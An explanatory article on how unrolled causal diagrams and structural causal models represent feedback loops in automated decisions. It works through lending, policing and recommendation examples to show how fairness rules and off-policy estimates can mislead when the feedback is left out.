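# Causal diagrams of feedback loops in fairness and off-policy evaluation, and the risks of getting them wrong

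## What are feedback loops, causal diagrams and off-policy evaluation?

In automated decision-making, a feedback loop is a process in which a decision changes the people, behaviour or data that later decisions depend on. For example, suppose a bank uses credit scores to decide whom to lend to. A borrower who repays this year returns next year with a higher score, while one who defaults returns with a lower score or doesn't return. The bank's lending decisions therefore partly determine the scores on next year's applications. Researchers draw such processes as causal diagrams, in which arrows represent direct influence. They use the diagrams to work out whether a lending rule stays fair over many rounds, and to estimate from old records what a new rule would achieve, which is called off-policy evaluation.

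Credit scores can change by a lot. Between 2016 and 2019, a borrower's first serious delinquency on a student loan was associated with an average drop of 87 points for those who started below 620 and 171 points for those at 760 or above, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments* (2025), a post on the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Among borrowers who had recently defaulted, the average score fell from 567 to 476 in little more than a year, according to a later post, Liberty Street Economics' *Federal Student Loan Defaults Return After Pandemic Pause* (2026). Most of these borrowers will have no access to traditional credit while the default stays on their record, typically for seven years. The student loan probably does not account for the whole drop, since 56% of those with a credit card were behind on that too.

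A decision can affect later decisions through more than scores. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, reviewed 24 papers and sorted the loops in them by what the decision changes. A loan changes the borrower's recorded features, such as the score. Repeated refusals may discourage a group from applying, which changes the pool of applicants. When a bank charges a high interest rate because it expects a default, the rate makes the default more likely, so the decision changes the outcome. Decisions also shape the data for the bank's next model, because the bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Finally, a decision can change the person rather than the record, and Pagan and colleagues give the example of news recommendations that shift a reader's opinions. Some loops reduce a bias rather than doing harm.

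By 2020 researchers had modeled such loops in policing, hiring, lending and recommendation, using largely different methods. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (Creager, Madras and colleagues, 2020) proposed causal diagrams as a common language for all of these models.

### Arrows and missing arrows

A causal diagram has one node for each variable, and an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first may directly influence the second. It has no cycles, so a loop fits into it only if each year gets its own copy of the variables. For a single year of lending, four variables will do:

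- X, the applicant's credit score
- T, the decision (1 for a loan, 0 for a refusal)
- Y, whether the applicant would repay if the bank lent (1 for yes)
- X′, the applicant's score next year

Arrows run from X to T, from X to Y, and from X, T and Y to X′.

A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable. In the definition that Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, use, it has four parts: the variables inside the model, a set of background variables outside it, the equations, and a probability distribution over the background variables. For the bank the equations look like this, with U₁, U₂ and U₃ as independent background noise:

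- X = f₁(U₁)
- T = f₂(X, U₂)
- Y = f₃(X, U₃)
- X′ = f₄(X, T, Y)

Here U₃ might include lost jobs and lucky breaks, and U₂ might include whatever makes the bank treat two applicants with the same score differently. Once the noise terms have values, the equations determine the values of all the other variables.

The bank's records contain X, T and X′, but never the noise terms. They contain Y only for people who got a loan, a gap researchers call selective labels. Whether a variable counts as unobserved depends on who is looking. For example, one physician may prescribe without seeing a patient's DNA results, while a colleague has them. If one unobserved factor enters two equations, the diagram shows it as a dashed two-headed arrow. Suppose the bank's loan officers interview applicants, act on their impressions and write nothing down. If those impressions also predict repayment, T and Y have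 an unobserved common cause, or confounder, and the diagram should have a dashed two-headed arrow between them.

An arrow from X to Y means only that repayment may depend on the score, so an equation that ignores the score would still fit the diagram. Leaving the arrow out is a stronger claim because it rules out that influence. As Bareinboim and colleagues point out, the assumptions in a causal diagram lie in its missing arrows. Omitting a dashed arrow between T and Y from the bank's diagram amounts to claiming that loan officers act on nothing relevant to repayment except the score.

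The equations also contain assumptions. In the lending model of Creager and colleagues, an applicant's score stays the same if the bank refuses the loan. They concede that this may be inaccurate, since a refusal can cause financial trouble. If it is, the equation for X′ is wrong, but the arrow from T to X′ is still right.

### Seeing and doing

These methods are needed because records of what happened under one policy can mislead about what would happen under another. For example, suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants, of whom 500 have low scores and repay with probability 0.5, and 500 have high scores and repay with probability 0.9. The bank's old policy accepts 10% of the low scorers and 90% of the high scorers, choosing at random within each score band.

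The bank therefore makes 500 loans, 50 to low scorers and 450 to high scorers. On average, 25 of the low scorers and 405 of the high scorers repay, so the repayment rate among accepted applicants is 86%. If the bank lent to every applicant, the rate would be 70%, because all 500 low scorers would get loans, and 250 of them would repay along with 450 high scorers. An analyst who knew only the rate among accepted applicants might expect it to stay at 86%.

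No applicant has changed between the two calculations. What differs is the mix:

- seeing: 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.86
- doing: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70

The weights in the top line are the shares of low and high scorers among people who got loans, and those in the bottom line are their shares among all applicants. The 0.86 is P(Y = 1 | T = 1), the probability of repayment given that the records show a loan. The 0.70 is P(Y = 1 | do(T = 1)), the probability of repayment if every applicant gets a loan. The "do" marks an atomic intervention, which sets a variable to a constant. Here it removes every arrow into T from the diagram, replaces the equation for T with T = 1, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

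In the bank's case, seeing only makes the result look better than it is. Bareinboim and colleagues invent a clinic where seeing makes the better treatment look worse. Patients' ages are spread evenly over a scale from 0 to 1, and the records omit them. Physicians give treatment A to patients at 0.8 or above and treatment B to everyone younger. Patients on treatment A recover if they are younger than 0.4. Treatment B works only below a lower cut-off, say 0.2. The records then show that nobody on treatment A recovers and that 25% of patients on treatment B do. Yet if every patient got treatment A, 40% would recover, against 20% if every patient got treatment B. Treatment A looks worse in the records because the physicians give it only to patients whom neither treatment can help.

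The diagram alone does not show which treatment is better, either. If treatment B's cut-off is raised from 0.2 to 0.6, B becomes the better treatment, but the arrows in the diagram stay the same. Many structural causal models fit the same causal diagram, and some of them lead to opposite decisions.

As in the toy population, real lending records include repayment outcomes only for applicants who received loans. In the 2012 data that *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses, the American online lender LendingClub received 390,644 applications and made 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 (about 16%) defaulted. The other 337,277 applications have no repayment outcome. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) describes a German bank that declined the applicants it judged most likely to default. It accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants, and only 169 of those defaulted. Neither default rate is a reliable estimate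 of what the rate would be if the lender approved everyone.

### From a single action to a policy

A new policy is a more realistic proposal for a bank than lending to everybody. A policy is a rule for turning what the bank knows about a person into a decision. A policy intervention replaces the old decision equation with the new rule and leaves all other equations as they are. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2020), a shorter case study that shares its main title with the paper by Creager and colleagues, distinguishes a policy intervention, which applies a new treatment function, from an atomic intervention, which sets every treatment to 1.

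Suppose the bank plans to accept every high scorer and half of the low scorers. Out of 1,000 applicants it would make 750 loans, and 450 + 125 = 575 borrowers would repay, a rate of about 0.77. The calculation takes the repayment probabilities from the old records, 0.9 for high scorers and 0.5 for low scorers, and changes only the number accepted in each band. This is valid as long as the new rule doesn't change the repayment equation and the old loans within each band went to typical applicants.

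This is off-policy evaluation in miniature: estimating what a new policy would achieve from data collected under a different one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the general target for a policy π over H rounds of decisions as

J(π) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … + γᴴ⁻¹R_H]

Here R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards in each round if π made the decisions, and γ is a discount factor that can give later rounds less weight. The expectation is over what would happen under π, but the data were collected under a different policy. Estimating the expectation from these data requires assumptions, and much of the work is using the diagram to check whether they hold.

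Banks, courts and hospitals often cannot simply try a new policy and observe the results. Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) explain in *Simulating Eutopia* that to measure long-term harm to a protected group by live test, a bank must deploy rules that it expects to fail. They consider that ethically indefensible and incompatible with fair-lending regulations. Existing credit datasets are little help, because each is a snapshot under one fixed acceptance rule. In hospitals, most work of this kind relies on old records because unsafe exploration is unacceptable, as Zhao (2026) explains in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*. Those records have the same flaw as the invented clinic's, because the sickest patients get different treatments for reasons that are only partly recorded.

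The question arises when courts decide whom to release before trial. If a proposed rule would release a defendant whom a judge detained, nobody knows whether that defendant would have returned for trial. *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) treats this as a problem of off-policy evaluation, which it calls "offline policy evaluation". Judges may also act on information that isn't recorded, and *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) warns that estimates that ignore this can be badly biased. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) uses New York City data to assess several policies, including releasing every defendant, which is like a lender approving every applicant.

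Researchers do sometimes have experimental data. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a randomised controlled trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a risk tool for American judges making pretrial decisions. But judges, not a lottery, still decided who went free, so the analysis has to assume that the researchers know what the judges knew. This is plausible here because the researchers could see all the information available to the judges.

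### What counts as fair, and over how many rounds

A new policy can raise profit and still treat two groups very differently. Researchers often use four measures of fairness, each of which requires some rate to be equal in both groups. The table lists them with an example in which the 1,000 applicants are split into two equal groups, with high scores for 70% of group 1 and 30% of group 2, and the bank uses its old policy, which ignores group.

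| Measure | The rate that should be equal | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Applicants who get a loan | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Equal opportunity | Applicants who get a loan, among those who would repay | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Accuracy parity | Correct decisions (a loan for someone who would repay, a refusal for someone who would not) | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Qualification parity | Applicants who would repay | 0.78 | 0.62 |

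The disparity is the difference between the groups on a measure. A policy that ignores group membership produces a disparity on all four measures here because the groups start with different scores. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, note that demographic parity is the only one of the four that does not depend on Y. Computing the other three requires knowing whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

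All four describe a single round, but lending goes on for years. The usual mathematical model of repeated decisions is the Markov decision process. It consists of states (here, applicants' scores), actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Given the current state and action, that probability doesn't depend on earlier history.

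The transition probabilities in a Markov decision process can come from observing actions or from intervening on them. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a stockroom in which the manager's slips affect both the order and the stock. In the records, when the room was empty and the manager ordered nothing, it was full the next day 10% of the time. If somebody else imposed the same non-order on an empty room, it would be full 82% of the time. (This is a toy example, with slips so common that an empty room usually fills without an order.) Either figure could be used as a transition probability, but only the 82% predicts what would happen under a new ordering policy. Zhao therefore cautions against treating the assumption of a Markov decision process as proof that there is no confounding.

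The same caution applies to diagrams. The bank's 0.70 depended on its records and on the assumption that no dashed arrow connects the decision and repayment. Drawing the diagram lets people see and dispute that assumption, and Creager and colleagues hope that people without technical training will join in. They also acknowledge that causal conclusions often rest on assumptions that are hard to test. If the loan officers acted on something they never recorded, the bank would still calculate 0.70, and that could be wrong. Showing an assumption in a diagram doesn't make it true, so it remains unclear how far anyone can rely on the diagram's conclusions about an untried policy.

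## How can a diagram without cycles represent a feedback loop?

A credit score influences a lending decision, which in turn influences the score. The one-year bank diagram avoids a cycle by giving next year's score its own node, X′. Giving every variable a separate node for each year produces an unrolled diagram, in which no arrow points backwards in time. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) describes unrolling as economists' standard way to resolve the loops in many of their models, such as income raising consumption and consumption raising income. In the unrolled version, income in one period affects consumption in the next, which then affects income.

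### The Fair-MDP

Creager and colleagues illustrate the idea with a deliberately small model that they call the Fair-MDP, after the Markov decision process. A person's group, A, never changes, so it gets a single node. The person's features X (here just the credit score) and the decision T get a new copy in each round: X₀ and T₀, then X₁ and T₁, and so on up to a final round K. With U, V and W as independent noise, the equations are:

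- A = f_A(U)
- X₀ = f₀(A, V₀)
- Tₖ = f_T(Xₖ, A, Wₖ)
- Xₖ₊₁ = f_X(Xₖ, Tₖ, A, Vₖ₊₁)

To draw the diagram, add an arrow to each variable on the left from every variable on the right of its equation, leaving out the noise. Each arrow stands for a claim:

- A → X₀: the groups may start with different scores.
- Xₖ → Tₖ: the bank may look at the current score.
- A → Tₖ: the bank may treat two people with the same score differently because of their group.
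- Xₖ → Xₖ₊₁: next year's score may depend on this year's.
- Tₖ → Xₖ₊₁: the decision may change next year's score. Without this arrow there would be no feedback.
- A → Xₖ₊₁: the same score and the same decision may lead to different scores next year, for example if one group has less savings to fall back on.

No arrow points into A, so no decision can change a person's group. No arrow runs from an old decision to a new one, so a past refusal counts against an applicant only if it lowered the score. Repayment has no node, so f_X must include any effect it has on the score. f_T and f_X are not indexed by round, so the bank applies the same rule every year and scores respond to it in the same way.

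Despite its name, the Fair-MDP is not quite a Markov decision process, because the borrower's group, A, has an arrow into every round, so earlier history can help to predict the next score. Suppose a loan raises scores by 20 points in group 1 and by 10 in group 2. Two borrowers got loans last year, when one had a score of 610 and the other 620, and both now have 630. The first must belong to group 1 and the second to group 2, so if both get another loan today, they will have 650 and 640 next year. Last year's score helps to predict next year's only because it reveals the borrower's group. It adds nothing if the analyst already knows A, in which case the process is Markov, but an analyst whose records omit A can't assume that it is.

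### How the gap grows

In a simplified example, two groups have average scores of 620 and 580, and everyone has exactly their group's average. The bank lends to anyone with a score above 600. A score rises by 20 after an acceptance and falls by 20 after a refusal. Applying the equations round by round gives the first three rows of the table.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
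| Group 1 | 620 | 640 | 660 | 680 | 700 | 720 |
| Group 2, if a refusal costs 20 points | 580 | 560 | 540 | 520 | 500 | 480 |
| Gap | 40 | 80 | 120 | 160 | 200 | 240 |
| Group 2, if a refusal changes nothing | 580 | 580 | 580 | 580 | 580 | 580 |
| Gap | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 | 140 |

Neither the bank's rule nor the equation that updates the scores uses group. Group affects only people's starting scores, yet the gap between groups grows sixfold in five rounds.

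In the last two rows, a refusal leaves the score unchanged, as Creager and colleagues assume in their lending model. Group 2 then stays at 580 and the gap reaches 140. Both cases have the same diagram and differ only in f_X. The arrows don't specify this equation, so they don't determine whether group 2's score falls or stays the same.

The assumption that everyone has their group's average score also matters. Creager and colleagues are right to say only that one "might" expect a feedback loop when the groups start unevenly and the bank uses a threshold. Suppose half of each group starts 40 points above the average and half 40 points below, and a refusal again lowers a score by 20 points. Group 1 has people at 660 and 580, and group 2 has people at 620 and 540. The bank accepts the upper half of each group and refuses the lower half. Both averages stay the same, so the gap between the groups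 remains 40 points indefinitely. But the gap inside each group grows from 80 to 280 points in five rounds, which no measure of average disparity between groups would detect.

The unrolled diagram can also be used to study temporary rules. In the earlier simple case, everyone has their group's average score and a refusal lowers a score by 20 points. Suppose the bank lowers its threshold to 570 for one round. Group 2 rises to 600, which is still not above the usual threshold, so the bank refuses it the following year and the decline resumes. If the bank keeps the lower threshold for two rounds, group 2 reaches 620. From then on it qualifies under the old rule, both groups rise together, and the gap stays at 40. Real scores don't move in even steps of 20, but working out the effects of a temporary rule requires a diagram with more than one round.

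### Where the loop runs

In the Fair-MDP, decisions feed back only through X. Pagan and colleagues distinguish five types of feedback loop. In an unrolled diagram, each type corresponds to an arrow from the decision to a different node.

| Type of loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | The person's recorded features | A platform's recommendations determine what people watch, and it records their viewing time as interest |
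| Individual | The person's actual characteristics | Applicants become better qualified to meet a college's published admission rule |
| Outcome | The outcome, before anyone observes it | A patient whom a model expects to die gets palliative care instead of a cure, and dies |
| Sampling | Who takes part in the next round | People whose accents a voice assistant misunderstands stop using it |
| ML model | The data for training the next model | An employer learns about the skills only of the people it hires |

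The first two are easy to confuse. A loan that makes a borrower better able to repay will change both the score and later repayments, while one that only adds a good entry to the credit file will raise the score without making the borrower safer. To show the difference, a diagram needs a separate node for creditworthiness, usually unobserved, with arrows to both the score and repayment. The Fair-MDP has only X. The one-year bank diagram has an arrow from score to repayment, and anyone who copies it into every round with the same equations assumes that a borrower whose score has risen really is a better risk.

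Pagan and colleagues find the same ambiguity in research on strategic behaviour, where many researchers assume that decisions change people's qualifications but often mean only their visible features. For example, a student who knows a college's admission rule might become better prepared for the course, or might only practise for the entrance test. Pagan and colleagues call such responses "adversarial", but they don't mean that the student has bad intentions.

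The one-year bank diagram has no arrow from the decision to repayment, so it rules out an outcome loop. A modeller who thinks high interest rates cause defaults would have to add that arrow. Even then, Pagan and colleagues count this effect as a loop only if somebody uses the outcome again, for instance to retrain the model. Retraining alone does not create a loop either. If the bank learned whether every applicant would have repaid, its new data would not depend on its decisions. One lending system can contain all five loops.

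### Groups and markets as nodes

An unrolled diagram can show a feedback loop through a whole population rather than one person. Creager and colleagues redraw several earlier models as causal diagrams, and three of them have this kind of loop.

The first is a 2018 model by Hashimoto and colleagues, which could describe a speech recogniser. In each round, the developer retrains the recogniser on its current users, who belong to groups that the developer cannot see. Each group's way of speaking stays the same, but its size changes. The trained parameters determine each group's error rate, which determines how many of its members stay, and those who stay supply the data for the next set of parameters. Overall accuracy may improve as a badly served group shrinks. Suppose the recogniser is right 95% of the time for the 90% of users in the majority and 70% of the time for the rest, so its overall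 accuracy is 92.5%. If the minority falls to 2% of users and its accuracy drops to 65%, overall accuracy rises to 94.4%. In the redrawn diagram, the learning algorithm is the policy, and an analyst can also intervene on other equations, such as the one for how users respond to errors.

Pagan and colleagues simulated a simpler sampling loop on a platform with 1,000 users. A user who gets no recommendation leaves and is replaced by a newcomer, who is more likely to come from the larger group. Group 2, whose members were on average less interested in the item, began with 504 users. After 10,000 steps it had 89, and its share looked stable.

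In the second redrawn model, a lending model by Mouzannar and colleagues (2019), the rates at which the bank accepts qualified and unqualified members of a group affect what share of that group is qualified in the next round. A loan does not affect the future of the person who receives it. This is close to the opposite of the Fair-MDP, where each person's score responds to that person's own decisions.

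Hu and Chen's 2018 model of hiring has both levels. The state of the labour market consists of wages, each group's reputation, and the share of good workers among each group's permanent employees. In each round, a new cohort of workers enters, responds to the wages offered, and chooses how much to invest in qualifications and how hard to work. The results affect those workers' own chances of being hired later and their group's reputation, which later cohorts inherit. *Closing the Loop* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023), a short version of their classification, lists this model as an adversarial individual loop and Hashimoto's as a sampling loop. Each label names only one of the several routes shown in the diagrams.

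### What unrolling costs

The modeller has to choose a time step. Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, a doctoral thesis on causality over time, assumes that causes come strictly before their effects, so nothing can influence anything else within a step. The Fair-MDP is less strict, since the score affects the decision in the same round, but the influence can go only one way. If the step is too long, the diagram has a cycle again. For example, a card issuer might adjust credit limits every month in response to balances, which respond to the limits. A diagram with one node per year for limits and one for balances would need arrows in both directions. Very short steps make delayed effects harder to represent. If a refusal takes three years to affect a score, a monthly diagram needs an arrow that spans 36 steps, or an extra variable that stores the refusal in the meantime.

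The diagram also ends at round K, and extrapolating past it is risky. In the example, group 1 would have a score of 860 by round 12. The highest score in the data that Creager and colleagues use is 850, so the rule of adding 20 points must fail before then. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) avoids writing out the copies by defining a diagram for one period that recurs. So far the framework covers only a single decision-maker, and a recurring diagram still depends on its equations staying the same.

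Beretta calls this last requirement autonomy and gives the climate as an example where it may not hold. If the model omits natural influences that drift over the decades, the effect of emissions on temperature may seem to change. A recession could likewise make the equation for credit scores seem to change. Adding the missing variable would solve the problem, if someone can measure it.

Perhaps the strongest assumption is that a decision about one person does not affect anyone else. The Fair-MDP gives each person a separate chain, with no arrows between chains. This assumption is wrong if the bank has a fixed amount to lend, because lending to one applicant then means refusing another. It is also wrong whenever the bank retrains its model, because last year's defaults change this year's rule for everybody.

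An unrolled diagram doesn't have to treat people as independent. It can include nodes for groups or markets, as in Hu and Chen's model, to represent the connections between people. But one labour market provides only one example of the process, far fewer than ten thousand independent applicants would. Beretta points out that data on systems over time usually consist of a single trajectory, which leaves little chance to check assumptions against repeated trials.

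### Models that keep the cycle

A structural causal model can also keep the cycle and treat its equations as simultaneous. Suppose investment is 20, consumption is 20 plus 0.8 times income, and income is consumption plus investment. Only an income of 200 satisfies both equations. If investment rises to 30, the solution is an income of 250. Ambuehl and colleagues explain that an acyclic diagram can represent such a static system through its reduced form, in which income and consumption each depend directly on investment and the loop disappears. In the unrolled version, consumption responds to the previous period's income, so after investment rises, income goes from 200 to 210, then 218, then 224.4, and approaches 250.

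The simultaneous equations give the end point but not the path to it, and the process they describe may never reach that point. Cyclic equations can have no solution or several, so modellers often restrict themselves to systems that have exactly one, even after an intervention. But having a single solution doesn't guarantee that the process will settle there. If consumers spent 1.25 of every extra unit of income, the original equations would still have a single solution, an income of −160, but in the unrolled version, income that starts at 200 would grow without limit.

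Beretta regards static causal models as compressed versions of processes that unfold over time, and asks when the compression is legitimate. One of the sufficient conditions he uses is, roughly, that each step brings any two starting values closer together on average. The bank's threshold instead pushes apart scores on either side of 600. If approval raises a score by 20 points and refusal lowers it by 20, applicants with scores of 601 and 599 are 2 points apart this year and 42 points apart next year. The scores in that example never settle, so a static model has no equilibrium to describe.

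Even when a process does settle, its equilibrium may not be the most useful thing to know. If a government fixed the number of births, the age structure would take about 110 years to settle, and the government would care about the workforce and pensions in the meantime. Populations of predators and prey rise and fall in cycles, which an equilibrium point doesn't describe. An intervention can also destroy the equilibrium. In one of Beretta's examples, two variables keep each other stable, like a cart that moves to balance an upright pole. If an intervention holds the first variable at zero, the second grows by about 41% at every step.

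Performative prediction, the study of models whose deployment changes the data they predict, also relies on an idea of equilibrium. A model is stable if retraining it on the data that result from its deployment gives the same model. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that the basic version has no memory, so the world responds to each model as if it were the first. The basic version therefore doesn't describe a score that builds up over several rounds.

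System dynamics is a modelling tradition built around feedback, and its causal loop diagrams show the cycle directly. Each arrow has a plus sign if the effect moves in the same direction as the cause, and a minus sign if it moves in the opposite direction. As *Financial toxicity among cancer survivors* explains, a loop with an even number of minus signs is reinforcing and one with an odd number is balancing. In the lending example, a higher score makes a loan more likely and a loan raises the score, so the loop has no minus signs and is reinforcing.

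Lam (2024), in *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness*, uses a loop diagram for two groups that compete for the same resources. Past success brings one group more resources and leaves less for the other, until some limit slows the leader down. An unrolled acyclic diagram can also model feedback, although Lam says that acyclic diagrams cannot and likens them to snapshots of a loop diagram. That claim holds only for acyclic diagrams with one copy of each variable. Unlike the arrows in a causal diagram, those in a loop diagram show whether each effect is positive or negative. A loop diagram can also mark delays and fit the whole system into a small picture. Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020), in *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary*, recommend this kind of modelling to involve people whom a system affects, partly because nobody can keep track of all the feedback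 and delays in their head.

A loop diagram does not show the size of an effect, however. The lending loop is reinforcing whether the gap reaches 240 or 140. The signs also don't determine long-run behaviour. Pagan and colleagues note that a reinforcing loop can level off and a balancing one can be unstable. Loop diagrams also lack the rules that acyclic diagrams have for working out from records what an intervention would do. In *Long drives and red tape*, which maps rural veterans' access to primary care, "causal" refers only to the direction of influence as participants understand it. To get numbers, system dynamics modellers add equations and compute the variables one time step after another, which unrolls the loop.

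## What happens to fairness when the feedback is left out?

Deleting the arrow from T to X′ in the bank's diagram amounts to claiming that a loan has no effect on next year's score. If loans do affect scores, the diagram is structurally misspecified, meaning its arrows don't match the world. People can make the same error without drawing a diagram, by comparing lending rules on this year's acceptance rates and expecting the more equal rule to be better for the disadvantaged group. In models where the loop is known, researchers can check what the rule does once people respond and their records change.

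### Lending

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked whether fairness rules help the groups they are meant to protect. Their model covers a single round. A share πⱼ(x) of group j has score x, the bank lends to a fraction τⱼ(x) of those people, and an applicant with score x repays with probability ρ(x), whatever their group. A borrower's score changes by c₊ after repayment and by c₋ after default, so the expected change is

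Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x))

and the average score of group j changes by

Δμⱼ = Σₓ πⱼ(x) τⱼ(x) Δ(x)

The bank's expected profit on a loan has the same form, with a gain u₊ on repayment and a loss u₋ on default.

In their simulations, Liu and colleagues set the score changes to +75 and −150. In one version, the bank loses four times as much on a default as it gains on a repayment. Creager and colleagues use the same values, with a gain of 1 and a loss of 4. The two sides then break even at different points:

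- The borrower's expected change is 75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150, which is positive if ρ is above 2/3.
- The bank's expected profit is ρ − 4(1 − ρ) = 5ρ − 4, which is positive if ρ is above 0.8.

A loan to someone who repays with probability 0.9 benefits both the borrower and the bank on average. At 0.7, the borrower's credit score rises by 7.5 points on average, but the bank loses money. At 0.5, the score falls by 37.5 points on average, and the bank loses money too. A bank that cares only about profit lends only to people whose repayment probability is at least 0.8, so it never lends to people whose scores a loan would lower on average. If a fairness rule makes it lend to more of a group, it first reaches people between 0.8 and 2/3, whose scores rise on average. Below 2/3, each further loan lowers the borrower's score on average, even though the rule was meant to raise scores.

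Liu and colleagues' outcome curve plots the change in a group's average score against the share of the group that gets loans, when loans go to the highest scorers first. For example, suppose 20% of people in group A repay with probability 0.9, 20% with probability 0.7 and 60% with probability 0.5.

| Share of group A that gets loans | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| 20% (everyone above 0.8) | +10.5 |
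| 40% (everyone above 2/3) | +12 |
| 44% | +10.5 |
| 72% | 0 |
| 80% | −3 |
| 100% | −10.5 |

With no fairness rule, a profit-maximising bank would lend to 20% of the group. Lending to between 20% and 44% would leave the group better off than this, and lending to more than 44% would leave it worse off. At 72%, the group's average credit score would not change. Above 72% it would fall, which Liu and colleagues call active harm.

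A fairness rule's position on this curve depends partly on the other group. Suppose that in group B, 80% of people repay with probability 0.9 and the other 20% with probability 0.7, so a profit-maximising bank lends to 80% of the group. Under demographic parity (equal acceptance rates) or equal opportunity (equal acceptance rates among people who would repay), the bank picks the most profitable policy that meets the rule. The table shows how group A's average score then changes.

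| Group A's share of applicants | No rule | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | +10.5 | −3.0 | −2.9 |
| 22% | +10.5 | −3.0 | +12.0 |
| 30% | +10.5 | +12.0 | +12.0 |
| 60% | +10.5 | +10.5 | +10.5 |

The rows differ only in the sizes of the groups. When group A is small, the bank would rather make bad loans to A than give up good ones to B, so demographic parity pushes A's acceptance rate up to 80%. When A makes up 30% of applicants, those bad loans would cost too much, and the bank settles on 40% for both groups, which happens to be the best rate for A. When A is the majority, the bank meets the rule by cutting B's acceptance rate to 20%, and A gains nothing.

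Equal opportunity does better than demographic parity in the second row because it lets the bank lend to 49% of B and only 40% of A. But Liu and colleagues found that equal opportunity can also cause harm where demographic parity helps, so neither rule is always better.

Equal opportunity can even reduce lending to a disadvantaged group. Suppose 40% of group A repay with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.1, while 60% of group B repay with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.7. A profit-maximising bank lends to 40% of A and 60% of B. Its loans reach 86% of the people in A who would repay, but only 66% of those in B. Equal opportunity requires these two shares to be equal. If A is a minority, the cheapest way to equalise them is to cut A's acceptance rate from 40% to 31%.

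Liu and colleagues also ran the model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with a population that was 18% black and 82% white. When a default cost the bank four times what a repayment earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of black borrowers, while equal opportunity and maximizing profit alone did not. When a default cost ten times as much, none of the policies lowered it. A bank facing such losses lends only above a repayment probability of about 0.91, so it turns away more people who would benefit from a loan, and a fairness rule can help more of them. The same happens if the bank underestimates the group's scores. The credit scores are real, but the researchers chose the score changes of +75 for a repayment and −150 for a default.

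A bank that knows how loans change scores doesn't need either rule. Liu and colleagues suggest maximising the group's average gain directly, subject to a limit on lost profit. In the first example, the bank would lend to the 40% of group A above 2/3, however large the group was. This requires an accurate model of how loans change scores, and someone who omits the arrow doesn't have one.

Liu and colleagues stop after one round of lending because other economic changes might matter more over longer periods. D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues simulated the same lending problem over many rounds, as Srinivasan (2020) describes in *ML-fairness-gym*. According to Palit and colleagues, the simulated bank that followed equal opportunity harmed the disadvantaged group in the long run, while the profit-maximising bank did not.

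The simulations also showed that a bank can satisfy equal opportunity every year and still violate it over the whole period. Suppose that in the first year a bank accepts 50% of the applicants in each group who would repay, and in the second year it accepts 90%. Group 1 has 100 such applicants in the first year and 300 in the second, while group 2 has 100 in each year. Over the two years, the bank accepts 320 out of 400 in group 1 (80%) and 140 out of 200 in group 2 (70%). Srinivasan identifies this as Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every part of the data disappears in the total. Equal rates each year don't guarantee equal rates overall when lending itself changes how many people in each group qualify.

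### Policing

A loan changes the borrower, but a decision can also create a feedback loop by changing only the records. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied systems that use recorded crime to decide where to send police. Their simplest model has two areas, A and B, and one officer. An urn contains a red ball for each incident on record in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day goes as follows:

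1. Someone draws a ball at random, and the officer goes to the area that matches its colour.
2. The officer discovers a crime with probability λ_A in area A or λ_B in area B.
3. The ball goes back into the urn, along with another of the same colour if the officer discovered a crime.

If the two crime rates are equal, an ideal system would learn to split patrols evenly. In the urn, A's long-run share of patrols is instead random, with a distribution that depends on the initial balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely. The system doesn't learn that the crime rates are equal, because it records crimes only in the area it chose.

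If the crime rates differ at all, the share of patrols going to the area with more crime tends to 100%. Suppose the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B. With n_A red balls and n_B black ones, the probability that the next new ball is black is

n_Bλ_B / (n_Aλ_A + n_Bλ_B)

When the urn has equal numbers of each colour, the probability that the next new ball is black is 11/21, or about 52%. That is also the share of patrols B should get under the goal Ensign and colleagues set, which is to allocate police in proportion to crime. But once 52% of the balls are black, B gets more patrols, and the probability that the next new ball is black rises to about 55%. The share of black balls keeps rising because a new ball is always more likely to be black than a ball already in the urn.

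This result describes the limit, which may be a long way off. If an urn that starts evenly filled follows its average path, the number of red balls has to grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion before B gets 90% of the patrols. A larger difference in crime rates makes the process much faster. Discarding old records, as real systems do, also makes it much faster, because new incidents then make up more of the data.

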